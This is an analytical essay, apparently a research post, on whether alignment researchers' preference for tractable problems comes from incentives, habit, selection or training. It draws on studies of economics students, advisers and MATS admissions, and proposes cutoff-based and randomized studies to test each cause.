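In the habit field, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 50 percentage points at the first free choice to 25 at the second and 12.5 at the third, because chance keeps moving people between hard and tractable problems. An investigator who waited five projects before checking might miss an effect that was large at the start. But a difference at the first free choice may only reflect leftover work from the assigned project.

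Applicants bring habits with them. If an admissions panel starts accepting fewer people from a discipline where everyone works on benchmarks, it may be screening out habits that doctoral programmes created. The share of the intake working on tractable problems would fall because of selection, but earlier training would still explain why the applicants differed. A new intake may also have different skills, and mentors may offer them different projects, which would change the training too.

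### Causes that work through one another

Rewards can create habits. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), people automatically repeat behaviour that has often been rewarded in the same context. In alignment, this could begin with a newcomer's first grant. Suppose 100 people have the same leaning and habits as those in the habit field, but choose their own first projects. Without a reward, 40 would start on a tractable problem. If the funder of first grants pays for legible results, and this adds 0.8 to the sum, 80 would. Habit then keeps the number at 80 when they move to posts with no conditions attached.

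Suppose the funder now drops the rule. Researchers past their first grant carry on as before, and an investigator who follows only them will conclude that rewards have nothing to do with the preference for tractable problems. But among new arrivals, only 40 of 100 start on tractable problems, and 60 choose one for their second project. The test therefore has to include people who have not yet chosen their first problem.

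Rewards can also affect who enters the field. Someone who likes open-ended problems may see that fellowships and employers want papers within a year, and go into mathematics instead. Everyone who does apply might be happy to work on tractable problems whatever the pay. Ending the reward for current researchers would then change nothing, and an admissions panel that wanted different people would find few among its applicants. Incentives would still have caused the whole preference, by determining who applied. Hiring can have a similar effect. If AI companies reward engineering-heavy research and so recruit excellent engineers, those engineers may keep choosing projects where they can make immediate progress even after the companies stop asking for them.

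Lasting differences in rewards are easy to mistake for lasting differences between people. Suppose 80 researchers work for employers who want legible results and pick tractable problems 90% of the time, while 20 work for more patient employers and do so 40% of the time. Their records would look the same as those of the selection field. But if the 80 moved to the patient employers, they too would pick tractable problems 40% of the time. An investigator would need to know who pays each researcher, and on what terms, as well as what they work on.

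It can also be impossible to say what percentage of the preference each cause explains. Ignoring chance, suppose that out of 100 researchers, 40 would work on tractable problems in any case and 20 never would. For the remaining 40, a is −1.5, and habit and the reward each add 1. With both, the sum is 0.5 and they choose tractable problems, so 80 people work on them in total. With only one, the sum is −0.5 and they choose hard problems. If the reward is removed first, the number falls from 80 to 40, and ending the habit afterwards changes nothing, so by this measure the reward accounts for all 40. If the habit ends first, habit accounts for all 40 instead.

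Averaging the two orders would give each cause half the blame, but that split is only a convention. A funder who wants to change the field would do better to ask how many people would choose differently if one particular cause were addressed. Here, addressing either cause would change 40 people's choices, and addressing both would change no more than that.

Finally, records rarely go back to the start of a career. A study might treat a researcher's first project at MATS as her first choice, though she had already spent four years writing conference papers. If those years had given her a habit, it would influence that choice, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a personal leaning. The women in Heckman's data had been working, or not working, for decades before the surveys began. He predicted their earlier work experience from characteristics such as education and family background,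 and acknowledged that an exact treatment generally needs a person's whole history. Alignment researchers have shorter careers, so collecting their earlier papers, theses and jobs should be feasible. The projects they considered and dropped would be harder to recover.

### Why researchers' own accounts decide little

Asking researchers why they chose their problems doesn't settle the question either, because the same answer can have different causes. Suppose three researchers all say, perhaps sincerely, "Incremental work on current models is the most useful thing I can do." One has compared the options carefully and would switch if her estimates changed. Another has always worked this way and first thought of the reason when somebody asked. The third has eight months left on a grant and needs a paper, and over time she has come to believe the justification in her proposal.

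In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a newcomer called Carol flinches from a hard problem and may say that it is impossible without a simplifying assumption. Wentworth reports second-hand that this behaviour apparently appeared very reliably at a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt. If so, people can talk themselves into an easier problem even when no grant is at stake.

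Psychologists have more general reasons to distrust such explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses, and sometimes do not realise that something has influenced them. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied habits in an online experiment on helping behaviour among 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American college students. Habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but their explanations emphasised the inner states, even when they were paid for accuracy.

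Researchers may deliberate over a topic for months, write down their reasons and defend them to colleagues, so they may understand their choices better than the coffee drinkers did. The studies show only that an honest explanation can leave out a habit. Asking colleagues instead may not fix this, because the participants in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* made the same mistake when they explained other people's behaviour. Critics who describe what alignment researchers are thinking could make it too.

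When a researcher says she chose a project to keep her grant, her account deserves extra weight because the admission could embarrass her in front of a funder, so she has little reason to make it up. She could still be wrong about the cause, since she may have worked on the same kind of problem for years before the grant existed.

Interviews are more useful for facts that someone can check, such as which projects a researcher considered, when she dropped them and what conditions came with her funding. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* suggests also asking people how likely they would be to make a given choice, to complement records of what they did. For example, a researcher might put her chance of choosing a tractable problem at 80% under her present grant and 40% with five years of unconditional money. If many researchers gave that answer, and about 80% of those who then got unconditional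 money still chose tractable problems, they would have misjudged how much the grant conditions mattered to them. Habit would be one possible reason, and another would be that they had overestimated their ability to work on anything else.

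## Testing for selection: who enters, who is admitted and who stays

Researchers may misjudge why they chose a problem, but anyone can check who was in the field in a given year and what they were working on. By comparing two different years, an investigator can work out how much of a shift toward tractable problems came from people leaving, stayers changing topic, and new people arriving. This narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it.

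### Exit, within-person change and entry

Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 200 over five years, and the number working on tractable problems grows from 50 to 150, which raises their share from 50% to 75%. Of the original 100 people, 80 are still in the field. Among those 80, 46 worked on tractable problems at the start and 52 do now. Ninety-eight of the 120 newcomers also work on tractable problems.

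| People counted | On tractable problems | Share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at the start | 50 | 50% | |
| The 80 stayers, at the start | 46 | 57.5% | 7.5 (exit) |
| The same 80, five years later | 52 | 65% | 7.5 (within-person change) |
| All 200, five years later | 150 | 75% | 10 (entry) |

Exit raised the share because 16 of the 20 people who left had been working on hard problems. This is selection through retention, whether those people ran out of money or gave up for lack of progress, as Alice does in Wentworth's story. The within-person change can't be selection, because it compares the same 80 people at two dates. Rewards, new skills, better tools or a habit that builds up with each project could explain it.

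The sizes of the last two parts depend on whether the stayers' change is measured before or after adding the newcomers. The table measures it before, which gives 7.5 points for the stayers' change and 10 for entry. Stayers make up only 40% of the final field, so if their change is measured after, it moves the whole field by 3 points and entry accounts for 14.5. Both calculations are correct, so a study should report which one it uses.

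A rising share also doesn't mean that less work is being done on hard problems. In this example, 50 people work on hard problems at the start and 50 at the end, when 28 are stayers and 22 are newcomers. Anyone who thinks the newcomers have done harm needs to argue that they took money, mentors or attention that would otherwise have gone to hard problems.

People missing from the data can badly distort the split. Suppose that 10 of the 16 who seemed to leave hard problems are still working on them, alone and without publishing. The final field then has 210 people, of whom 71% work on tractable problems. The exit part falls from 7.5 points to about 1, and the entry part grows to nearly 14. An investigator who relies on publications would count those 10 people as having left, and so overstate the role of retention.

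### Why the entry part does not prove selection

About 82% of the newcomers work on tractable problems, compared with 65% of the stayers. The field may have been letting in a different kind of person, or mentors, first projects and employers may have steered the newcomers towards tractable problems after they entered. We can't tell which from the lists, because they only record what the newcomers are working on now.

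Suppose their application forms show that only 78 of the 120 wanted to work on tractable problems when they applied, which is 65%, the same as among the stayers. The other 20 changed direction after admission, perhaps because a mentor gave them a project or because the available jobs required it. Twenty people out of 200 is 10 percentage points, so training or incentives would explain the entire entry part.

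If all 98 already wanted tractable problems when they applied, the difference was there before admission. The investigator then needs the application forms of the people who were rejected. Suppose 1,200 people applied. If 780 of them (65%) wanted tractable problems, the admissions panel produced the difference through its choices. If 980 did (82%), the panel did not produce it, and either changing the panel's criteria or attracting different applicants could fix the mix.

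### What happens when a department hires a star

A study of biologists shows why it helps to measure newcomers by what they did before they arrived. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) followed 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They counted scientists as stars if citations to their past papers put them in the top 10%. Of the departments, 106 hired a star from elsewhere. They compared each of these departments before and after its first star arrived, using departments that never hired one or had not yet done so to allow for general trends.

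After the star came, output per scientist rose by about 46%, excluding the star's own papers. But the scientists who were already there showed no overall gain. The estimate for them was a fall of about 6%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 17% rise.

The change among recruits was much larger. Scientists who joined after the star had citation-weighted records 64% larger, on average, than those of earlier recruits. Agrawal and colleagues counted only papers from before the year of the move, so the new department's training and rewards can't explain the difference. The median scientist among these later recruits had been publishing elsewhere for nearly ten years.

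The average for existing staff combined two groups with different results. About 9% of staff had cited the star's work before the star came, and their output rose by 96%. For the rest, the estimate was a 16% drop, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. So a star did affect some colleagues directly, but too few to show up in the total.

A department that hires a star may also have just received a large donation, which would attract good recruits even without the star. The evidence against this explanation is fairly good. Output was flat in the years before the star arrived, the results changed little after accounting for grants from the US National Science Foundation, and developmental biology at the same universities did not improve. Agrawal and colleagues still call their findings "suggestive". They add that some stars may have negotiated jobs for particular people, in which case the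 star's reputation didn't attract those people.

The study's method applies to alignment better than its result does. The study measured how much people published and how often others cited their work, not whether they preferred tractable problems. One department's gain was also largely other departments' loss. If a well-known theorist joins an institute and ten theorists from other institutes follow, the institute's mix of researchers changes but the field's does not. Selection can change the whole field only when people enter or leave it.

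### Sorting by taste

People may also sort themselves before any panel sees them. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. They used "a taste for science" to mean such things as a desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and an interest in basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had less of this taste than those who preferred academia. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to application.

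The survey recorded which careers students preferred, not which jobs they later took. Students with the same training also do not all want the same things. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found that more than 1,900 doctoral candidates close to the job market differed in how much pay they would give up for the freedom to publish.

If alignment works the same way, a field that grows mainly through hiring by AI companies will attract more people who like applied work. But people with a taste for science don't necessarily prefer hard problems. Those who want independence and basic research may be drawn to them, while those who want publications and recognition have reason to avoid them. An investigator would have to measure these preferences separately, because a combined score could hide the difference.

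The timing of the measurement matters too. In *The declining interest in an academic career*, Roach and Sauermann (2017) surveyed 854 students at 39 American universities early in their doctorates and again three years later. In the first survey, 92% of those who would stay interested in an academic career were interested in basic research, compared with 87% of those who would lose interest in academia. In the second survey, the figures for the same groups were 92% and 53%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 39.

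Most of the difference between the two groups developed during graduate school, though someone who saw only the second survey would probably conclude that two kinds of people had entered. The academic job market doesn't seem to explain the change, since both groups had become more pessimistic about getting a faculty post, by 16 and 20 points. We can't say that training caused it either, because the students may have learned what they liked. Roach and Sauermann also formed the groups by how students' career interests changed, so some difference in related tastes was likely. Still, if we surveyed alignment researchers once, three years into their careers, we could easily mistake a later change for selection at entry.

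### Who gets into MATS

People close to MATS dispute Wentworth's picture of recruits as fairly typical science and engineering students. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, said its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. He also said that coding scores, mentors' ratings and later job placements had improved consistently.

A low acceptance rate doesn't tell us what kind of people got in, only that many applied. Wentworth and his critics could both be partly right if the fellows are exceptional machine learning engineers who lack the theoretical background he wants. To find out, we need to know what the fellows are selected for.

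*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes the summer 2026 admissions in detail, but its origin is uncertain. It reads like an internal MATS analysis, yet it names no author and does not appear on a MATS website, so MATS would need to confirm its figures before anyone relied on them. It reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or roughly 5%. A language model first screened out weak applications and then helped to score the rest. For the empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Machine learning engineering made up half of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics contributed 7% of the total score and machine learning engineering 17.5%.

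The formula also reduced an applicant's research skills score if their experience was not directly related to the work they applied to do. Direct experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. Suppose a physicist and a machine learning researcher both score 8 out of 10 for research skills, and the panel treats the physicist's experience as distant and the other applicant's as direct. The physicist gets 2.4 points toward the total and the machine learning researcher gets 4. Even if the physicist scored 10 in mathematics and the other applicant scored 0, that would make up only 0.7 points of the 1.6-point gap.

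If the description is accurate, the empirical track favoured people who could start on the kinds of project it already had. That would be expected of an empirical track, and MATS had a separate track for theory. We can't learn from the formula how many places each track had or how many people wanted them.

Mentors also made the final choices, which didn't always match the formula's scores. The unsigned analysis lists 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process. Fourteen of them scored too low to advance in the ordinary way, but eight of those 14 still received an offer or a place on a waiting list. Someone who studied only the scoring formula would misjudge who gets in.

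### What the mentors are looking for

Kidd has said that a growing number of mentors care mainly about "research execution ability (generally ML)" and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, which he thinks is good. He says the programme has moved from theoretical toward empirical mentors and agendas. The share of fellows strongly inclined toward new theoretical ideas seems to have fallen, though the number of such fellows has generally grown as the programme has expanded.

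This is the clearest evidence of selection at entry in alignment, because its source knows the admissions process and has no obvious reason to invent the claim. It doesn't show that the selection is a mistake. One defender argued that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can execute them. Another participant answered that ideas likely to solve alignment are still scarce. They disagree about what a sound comparison of expected value would favour, and we can't settle that with admissions data.

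A critic who hires for another organisation in the field doubted that rising mentor ratings show that fellows are getting better. If more mentors now want machine learning skill, ratings will rise when the programme finds people who have it, even if other qualities decline. He wanted to see the ratings broken down by mentor. Ratings from a mentor who took part in both 2022 and 2025 would give some idea of whether fellows had improved by the same person's standards, although those standards may also have changed.

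One forum member counted the mentors working on agency, the theory of what it is to have goals and act on them. An early cohort, probably the third, had six. A recent cohort listed five under "Agency", but only two of them studied the basic principles of agency. Two others worked on AI agents in the sense now used for products, and one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. The total number of mentors had grown, so the share working on agency fell by more than the drop from six to two suggests. This is one person's count of only one hard topic, with some uncertainty about the early cohort.

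The number could have fallen because MATS turned such mentors away or because fewer applied. Kidd reports that the programme accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. He also says that it considers the diversity of research topics when choosing mentors. A list of the rejected mentors and their topics would show where the change came from. Fellows' projects are less informative, because a fellow usually works on something the mentor has chosen and may have preferred another topic.

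Mentors can also select in the opposite direction. One mentor thought that legible projects benefit fellows' careers most, but looked for people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling pressure to produce anything. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills had wanted this kind of place, but found it very difficult to find a mentor who offered one and felt unsure about applying at all.

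### Training people for the jobs that exist

MATS has described one of its aims as meeting the talent needs of AI safety teams. A critic who otherwise thought highly of the programme objected that this aim is wrong if the field is heading in a poor direction. He imagined a field with 10,000 people in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, funding and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, so a programme that trained people for those jobs would preserve that division whether or not it was sensible.

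The argument explains why a mix would last but not, by itself, why it would shift. Suppose a programme adds 100 people to the earlier field of 200, in which 150 work on tractable problems. If the newcomers are split in the same proportions, 75 of them will work on tractable problems and the share will stay at 75%. The share rises only if tractable problems account for a larger share of the new jobs than of the existing field. If 90 of the 100 jobs are for tractable work, it rises to 80%.

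The critic attributed this to a feedback loop in which quick, legible work makes an area look productive, which attracts more money and people, who then produce more of the same. Companies that want machine learning researchers also have the most money to spend on hiring. In that case, incentives determine which jobs exist, and researchers are then selected to fill them.

Employers may also recognise some backgrounds more easily than others. They know what excellent work in MATS looks like, for example. One hiring manager recalled four people who had looked less committed to the field's values on paper than MATS applicants did. The manager thought the team might have missed two or three of them if the person reading their CVs had not noticed what made them stand out. Someone who has spent a year on an obscure theoretical problem may be just as easy to overlook, even if no employer objects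 to the choice of problem.

The critic accepted that training people for existing jobs is efficient and that MATS itself depends on funders. A programme that trained 50 agent theorists would help little if only five could find paid work afterwards. The others would have to leave or change topic, so the exit and within-person parts would grow instead of the entry part. He therefore wanted MATS to make the case to funders for work it considers important, as well as meeting existing demand.

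### The records that would settle it

The most useful data would show what all applicants, including those later rejected, wanted to work on before admission decisions were made. MATS may already have some of this data. According to the unsigned analysis, applicants in 2026 said at the first stage which tracks interested them, including theory and empirical research. An investigator could compare the share interested in theory among all applicants, those who reached the mentors and those who received offers. If the share fell at the scoring stage, the investigator could examine the scoring formula, or the mentors' choices if it fell later.

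Tracks are a crude measure, since theory can be routine and an experiment can address a very hard question. Applicants may also name the track they think has the most places. It would be better to ask them to describe the problem they would choose with two years of secure funding, on a form that the selectors never see. Raters who didn't know who had been admitted could then judge how tractable each problem was for the applicant who chose it.

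The forms would still miss people who never applied. Researchers could survey students in mathematics, physics and computer science to find out who had considered alignment and what put them off. Questions about the students' interests would have to come before any mention of the fellowships, or students might describe themselves as the kind of people the programmes want.

To test for selection through exit, an investigator would have to trace everyone who was in the field at the start, using old grant lists and workshop attendance as well as publications. They would also need to find out what each person who left had worked on, why they left and what they did next. In the invented field, 16 people left hard problems. If most of them later had secure research jobs elsewhere and still chose tractable problems, keeping them in alignment would probably have done less for the hard problems than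 the 7.5 points suggest.

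## Testing whether early training changes later choices

To test whether early training changes later choices, an investigator needs to compare newcomers whose training differed for some reason other than their own taste. Newcomers and mentors choose each other, so newcomers who train under mentors with tractable problems may already prefer such problems. They could go on to choose tractable problems more often than other newcomers do, even if the training had no effect.

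### Advisers whose patents nobody asked about

One such case comes from biomedicine. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017) studied young scientists choosing a postdoctoral adviser, the senior scientist they would work under for a few years after their doctorates. The young scientists chose by research topic and location. Advisers also differ in how commercially minded they are, and only some patent their discoveries. Azoulay and colleagues read 62 oral histories of scientists' careers and found no mention of advisers' commercial activity.

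In "partially deliberate" matching, people pair up based on the few things they care about, then spend years exposed to attitudes they never asked about. Advisees of patenting advisers later patented more. Because they were matched this way, the reason can't simply be that would-be patenters sought out advisers like themselves.

The oral histories alone don't settle the matter. If 62 scientists are a random sample and none had a given motive, up to about 5% of all scientists could still have it. People may also leave out a motive they would rather not admit.

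A bigger difficulty is that the factors that did guide the scientists' choice of adviser, such as their field, can themselves lead to patents. Suppose 100 young scientists work in a field close to medicine and 100 in a field far from it. In the first field 80 join a patenting adviser, and in the second 20 do. Suppose also that 30% of scientists in the first field and 10% in the second later patent, whichever kind of adviser they have. Of the 100 scientists with patenting advisers, 26 patent, compared with 14 of the 100 others. The advisers seem to make patenting more likely, even though they have no influence in this example.

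Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each person in inverse proportion to their estimated chance of getting the kind of adviser they got, given their field, location and record. In the example, someone from the second field with a patenting adviser had a 20% chance of getting one and counts as five people, while someone from the first field had an 80% chance and counts as 1.25. After weighting, both fields are equally represented under both kinds of adviser, and 20% of people patent under either kind, so the false effect disappears. In the real data, the effect of advisers remained after weighting.

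Weighting can only correct for recorded differences. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that influences which adviser a person gets but affects whether they patent only through the adviser. In a fellowship, it might be which mentors happened to have a free place that season. This analysis also suggested that advisers affect whether people patent. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that mentors can pass on more than their subject, at least for patenting in biomedicine.

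The method is harder to copy in alignment, because newcomers choose mentors partly by topic. Someone who wants to do theory applies to a theorist, so if she is still doing theory five years later, that doesn't show that the mentor influenced her. An investigator would have to compare mentors who work on the same topic but differ in ways applicants seldom ask about. Two interpretability mentors may differ in how long they stay with a question that isn't producing papers, or in how often they replace a question with one that has a benchmark. The investigator could score these tendencies from the work each mentor did before the fellow arrived, and then see what the fellow chose to work on after leaving.

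Even these differences may not be accidental for everyone, since at least one mentor and one applicant wanted a placement with no pressure for quick results. The comparison would be more convincing for fellows whose applications mention only the topic. We would still need a separate test to find out whether a mentor passed on a habit or a set of skills.

### Does studying economics make people selfish?

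Economists have argued about selection and training for more than forty years, using their own students as subjects. In an experiment that Marwell and Ames published in 1981, people divided money between a private account and a public one that benefited the whole group. Frank, Gilovich and Regan report in *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation* that economics students put an average of 20% of their money into the public account, compared with 49% for everyone else.

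The gap could arise because a course teaches students to expect selfishness and so to practise it, or because selfish people are drawn to economics. It might also reflect how selfishness is measured. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that a class might make students more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing what they do. Economics students may also treat a laboratory game as "an IQ test of sorts" and give the answer they learned in class.

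Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied donation decisions outside the laboratory. Every semester, all students at the University of Zurich had to say on their registration form whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both or neither. The records covered five semesters, 28,586 students and 96,783 decisions. The paper reports the share who gave to at least one fund.

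| Stage of study | Economics students | Other students | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 |
| Basic stage, about two years | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.9 |
| Doctorate | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 |

The first row is good evidence of selection, since economics students gave less even before they had any university teaching. It doesn't rule out an effect of earlier training. Students from high schools with an economic orientation were 3.9 points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier note that this could be due to selection or teaching. The gap at the first decision remained when they left those students out.

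The jump in the main stage may not be due to two years of economics, because the third row covers a different group of students from the second. Many students fail the exam between the stages, and those who pass may be less generous than those who drop out. Students also choose between business economics and political economics at this point, and most choose business. In the main stage, 54% of business students gave, compared with 66% of political economists, who study economic theory most intensively. The two groups already differed in the basic stage, when 61% of future business students and 73% of future political economists gave.

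Frey and Meier removed such differences by comparing each student with himself or herself in other semesters. This comparison excludes students who always gave or never gave, which left 7,129 people. An extra semester of economics made no statistically significant difference to whether they gave. Giving also fell in other subjects. Veterinary students became about 8 points less likely to give, relative to arts students, when they entered the main stage, a slightly larger fall than among business students. Someone who compared economics students only with arts students might have blamed economics for a change that veterinary students also went through.

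The estimated change was a slight fall per semester, which was not statistically significant. If that fall continued for eight semesters, a student who began with a 68% chance of giving would end with about 64%, with a margin of error from roughly 53% to 74%. The study therefore makes a dramatic effect of training unlikely, but doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

### Why the answers differ

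Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington and got a different answer. Students registering for classes between 1999 and 2002 could add $3 for WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 for a group that lobbied for affordable tuition (Bauman, The New York Times, 2011). According to figures quoted in *On Schools Function*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the shares were 10% and almost 15%.

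Bauman and Rose found a selection effect but no training effect among economics majors. They did find a training effect among students who took economics courses but majored in something else. Perhaps the majors already thought like economists when they arrived, so the courses had less to change. If alignment is similar, a study of fellows who picked like-minded mentors could find no effect of training, even though the same mentors would have changed fellows with different tastes.

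Critics also disputed whether the donations measured selfishness. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that a student may refuse to fund a left-leaning group because she disagrees with it. An Econlib blogger who offered to mediate (2011) sided with Landsburg. Bauman conceded on his site, Stand-Up Economist, that it was fair to doubt whether WashPIRG provides a public good, but he thought there was less reason to doubt this of the tuition group. He also pointed out that economics students gave less in Zurich, where the money went to students in need.

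The Zurich data still give Landsburg some support. In a separate survey with 2,321 usable replies, economics students were further to the right on average and more critical of the two funds. After Frey and Meier controlled for these opinions and for income, the only economics students still less likely to give were business students in the main stage. Beliefs could also explain choices in a study of fellows. If a mentor persuades a fellow that a tractable problem is worth more than she thought, she may later choose it because of that belief, and the investigator will wrongly record a habit. Asking fellows before and after the programme how much they think each kind of problem is worth would help to detect this error.

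More recent work measured students before and after a single course. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways a course could affect them. Students might absorb the model of a purely self-interested person, use it to excuse behaviour they would otherwise feel bad about, or adjust their values to fit what they are studying.

Girardi's *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including those in four intermediate microeconomics courses. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose economics students give away 40% of their money in a game at the start of term and 36% at the end, while other students go from 45% to 41%. The economics students are less generous at both dates, but both groups fell by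 4 points, so the estimated effect of the course is zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the course.

*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) found that taking a course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected others to be, whatever the course taught. But one course is only a little training. A comparison of first-term and final-term students in business administration and social work supported both selection and training as explanations. Final-term students have had years of teaching, but they are also the ones who didn't drop out, so the comparison has the same weakness as the main-stage figures from Zurich.

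The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The treatments included one semester in Massachusetts and a whole degree in Zurich, and the outcomes included dividing money in a game and refusing to give $3 to a lobby group. Selection appears most consistently, and the evidence for training is mixed. We can't tell from this evidence how large either effect is in alignment, where a fellow works closely with one mentor for months and may get a first job because of the project. That is far more intensive than a lecture course, and closer to the postdoctoral training that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

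### What fellowships know about their own effects

Alignment training programmes should be well placed to test whether early training changes later choices, because they keep records on thousands of applicants. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS. By her count, such programmes had received at least $70 million. None of the 17 had published a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people chosen by lottery. None had specified its measures of success before a cohort began, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

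Thomas-Walters thought MATS was one of the more open training programmes. Its alumni survey had a 46% response rate, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The survey also found that 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspected that such keen people would have entered the field anyway, in which case the survey may mostly reflect whom MATS selects.

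Surveys can be inaccurate even about simple facts. In Zurich, 73% of respondents said they gave to the funds, but only 68% of students did. Frey and Meier couldn't tell whether people had exaggerated or givers were more likely to reply. An alumnus who says a paper would not have existed without MATS is answering a much harder question, because he has to imagine a career he didn't have.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

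Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits those with 70 or more. Without the programme, an applicant's percentage chance of later working in AI safety would be their score minus 20, so someone who scores 60 would have a 40% chance. The programme adds 10 points. If rejected applicants score 50 on average and admitted ones 80, then 30% of the first group and 70% of the second later work in the field. Of that 40-point difference, 30 points come from selection and 10 from the programme. At the cutoff, the chance jumps from 50% to 60%, which is the programme's true effect.

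An investigator estimates the jump by fitting a line on each side:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + jump × (admitted) + c × (admitted) × (score − cutoff) + chance

Here "admitted" is 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. b allows for better applicants doing better even without admission, and c allows the slope to differ among those admitted. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, and that nobody can move a favoured applicant just over it.

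Noisy scores make that assumption easier to believe. Thomas-Walters compared a senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers with the same researcher's later revisions. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, so many ratings rose or fell by a point or more. The senior researcher had first rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If ratings are this uncertain, the order of applicants within a few points of a cutoff is close to random. However, one person's ratings are weak evidence about how an admissions panel performs, and a manager from another industry warned that panel members often score different qualities under the same label.

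Her main outcome was whether someone worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and her secondary outcome was publication. Public profiles often show both. Because the scores already exist, a programme could run the study on past cohorts if it has the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

Ryan Kidd of MATS had several objections. He said the programme aims to speed talented people into the field, not only to bring in people who would never have come. Powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and admitting slightly weaker fellows for an experiment could do real harm. Mentors are volunteers who make the final choice of fellows, and MATS can't force anyone on them. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme ends. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, a large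 grantmaker, had investigated MATS in detail but had not published the results.

Most of these are objections to randomising admissions, which another commenter had suggested. They are weak objections to a study of old records, which changes nobody's place and wastes no mentor's time. Thomas-Walters also replied that speed can be measured by comparing how long people on each side of the cutoff took to get their first role. She thought the urgency was a reason to do the retrospective study.

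A harder objection is that much of a programme's value may come from its few best fellows, and a study of the cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants would probably have succeeded anyway, so the programme may make the most difference to those near the cutoff. That is plausible for getting a job but less clearly true of problem choice, because a brilliant newcomer can be as impressionable as anyone else.

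The mentors' role also complicates the method at MATS. If the unsigned analysis of its 2026 admissions is right, some applicants with low scores received offers because a mentor wanted them. In that case, crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission by less than 100 percentage points. If the chance rises by 50 points and the outcome jumps by 5 points, the estimated effect of admission is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 points, for the people whose admission depended on the score.

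### Problem choice as the outcome

To find out whether a fellowship makes people prefer tractable problems, we have to measure what they choose to work on, rather than whether the fellowship gets them jobs. We can only do this for people who stay in research, because the others don't choose research problems.

Suppose 100 people fall just below the fellowship's admission cutoff and 100 just above it. Of those below it, 50 stay in the field, and 30 of the 50 (60%) work on tractable problems. Above it, admission lets another 30 people stay who would otherwise have left, and 26 of them prefer tractable problems. As a result, 56 of the 80 who stay (70%) work on tractable problems. The share is 10 points higher even though the fellowship has changed nobody's preference. An investigator should therefore report how many of the original 100 on each side work on tractable problems, how many work on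 hard ones and how many have left. It would also help to ask everyone, including those who left, which problem they would choose with secure funding.

A cutoff study also measures only the effect of a fellowship as a whole. Admission brings a mentor, a stipend, colleagues and a line on a CV, any of which might affect later choices. To find out whether the first project matters, the programme has to vary the project and keep everything else the same.

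A training programme could test this by assigning projects at random. Each mentor would choose a fellow in the usual way and then describe two projects they would be happy to supervise, one with a clear route to results within the programme and one without. If the fellow is willing to do either, a coin toss decides. This avoids much of Kidd's difficulty, because no mentor has to take an unwanted fellow and nobody loses a place. Random assignment in training also has precedent. Yale Law School randomly assigns first-term students to instructors who teach the same required subjects in very different ways, and economists have used this to study how teaching affects students' views on distributing money.

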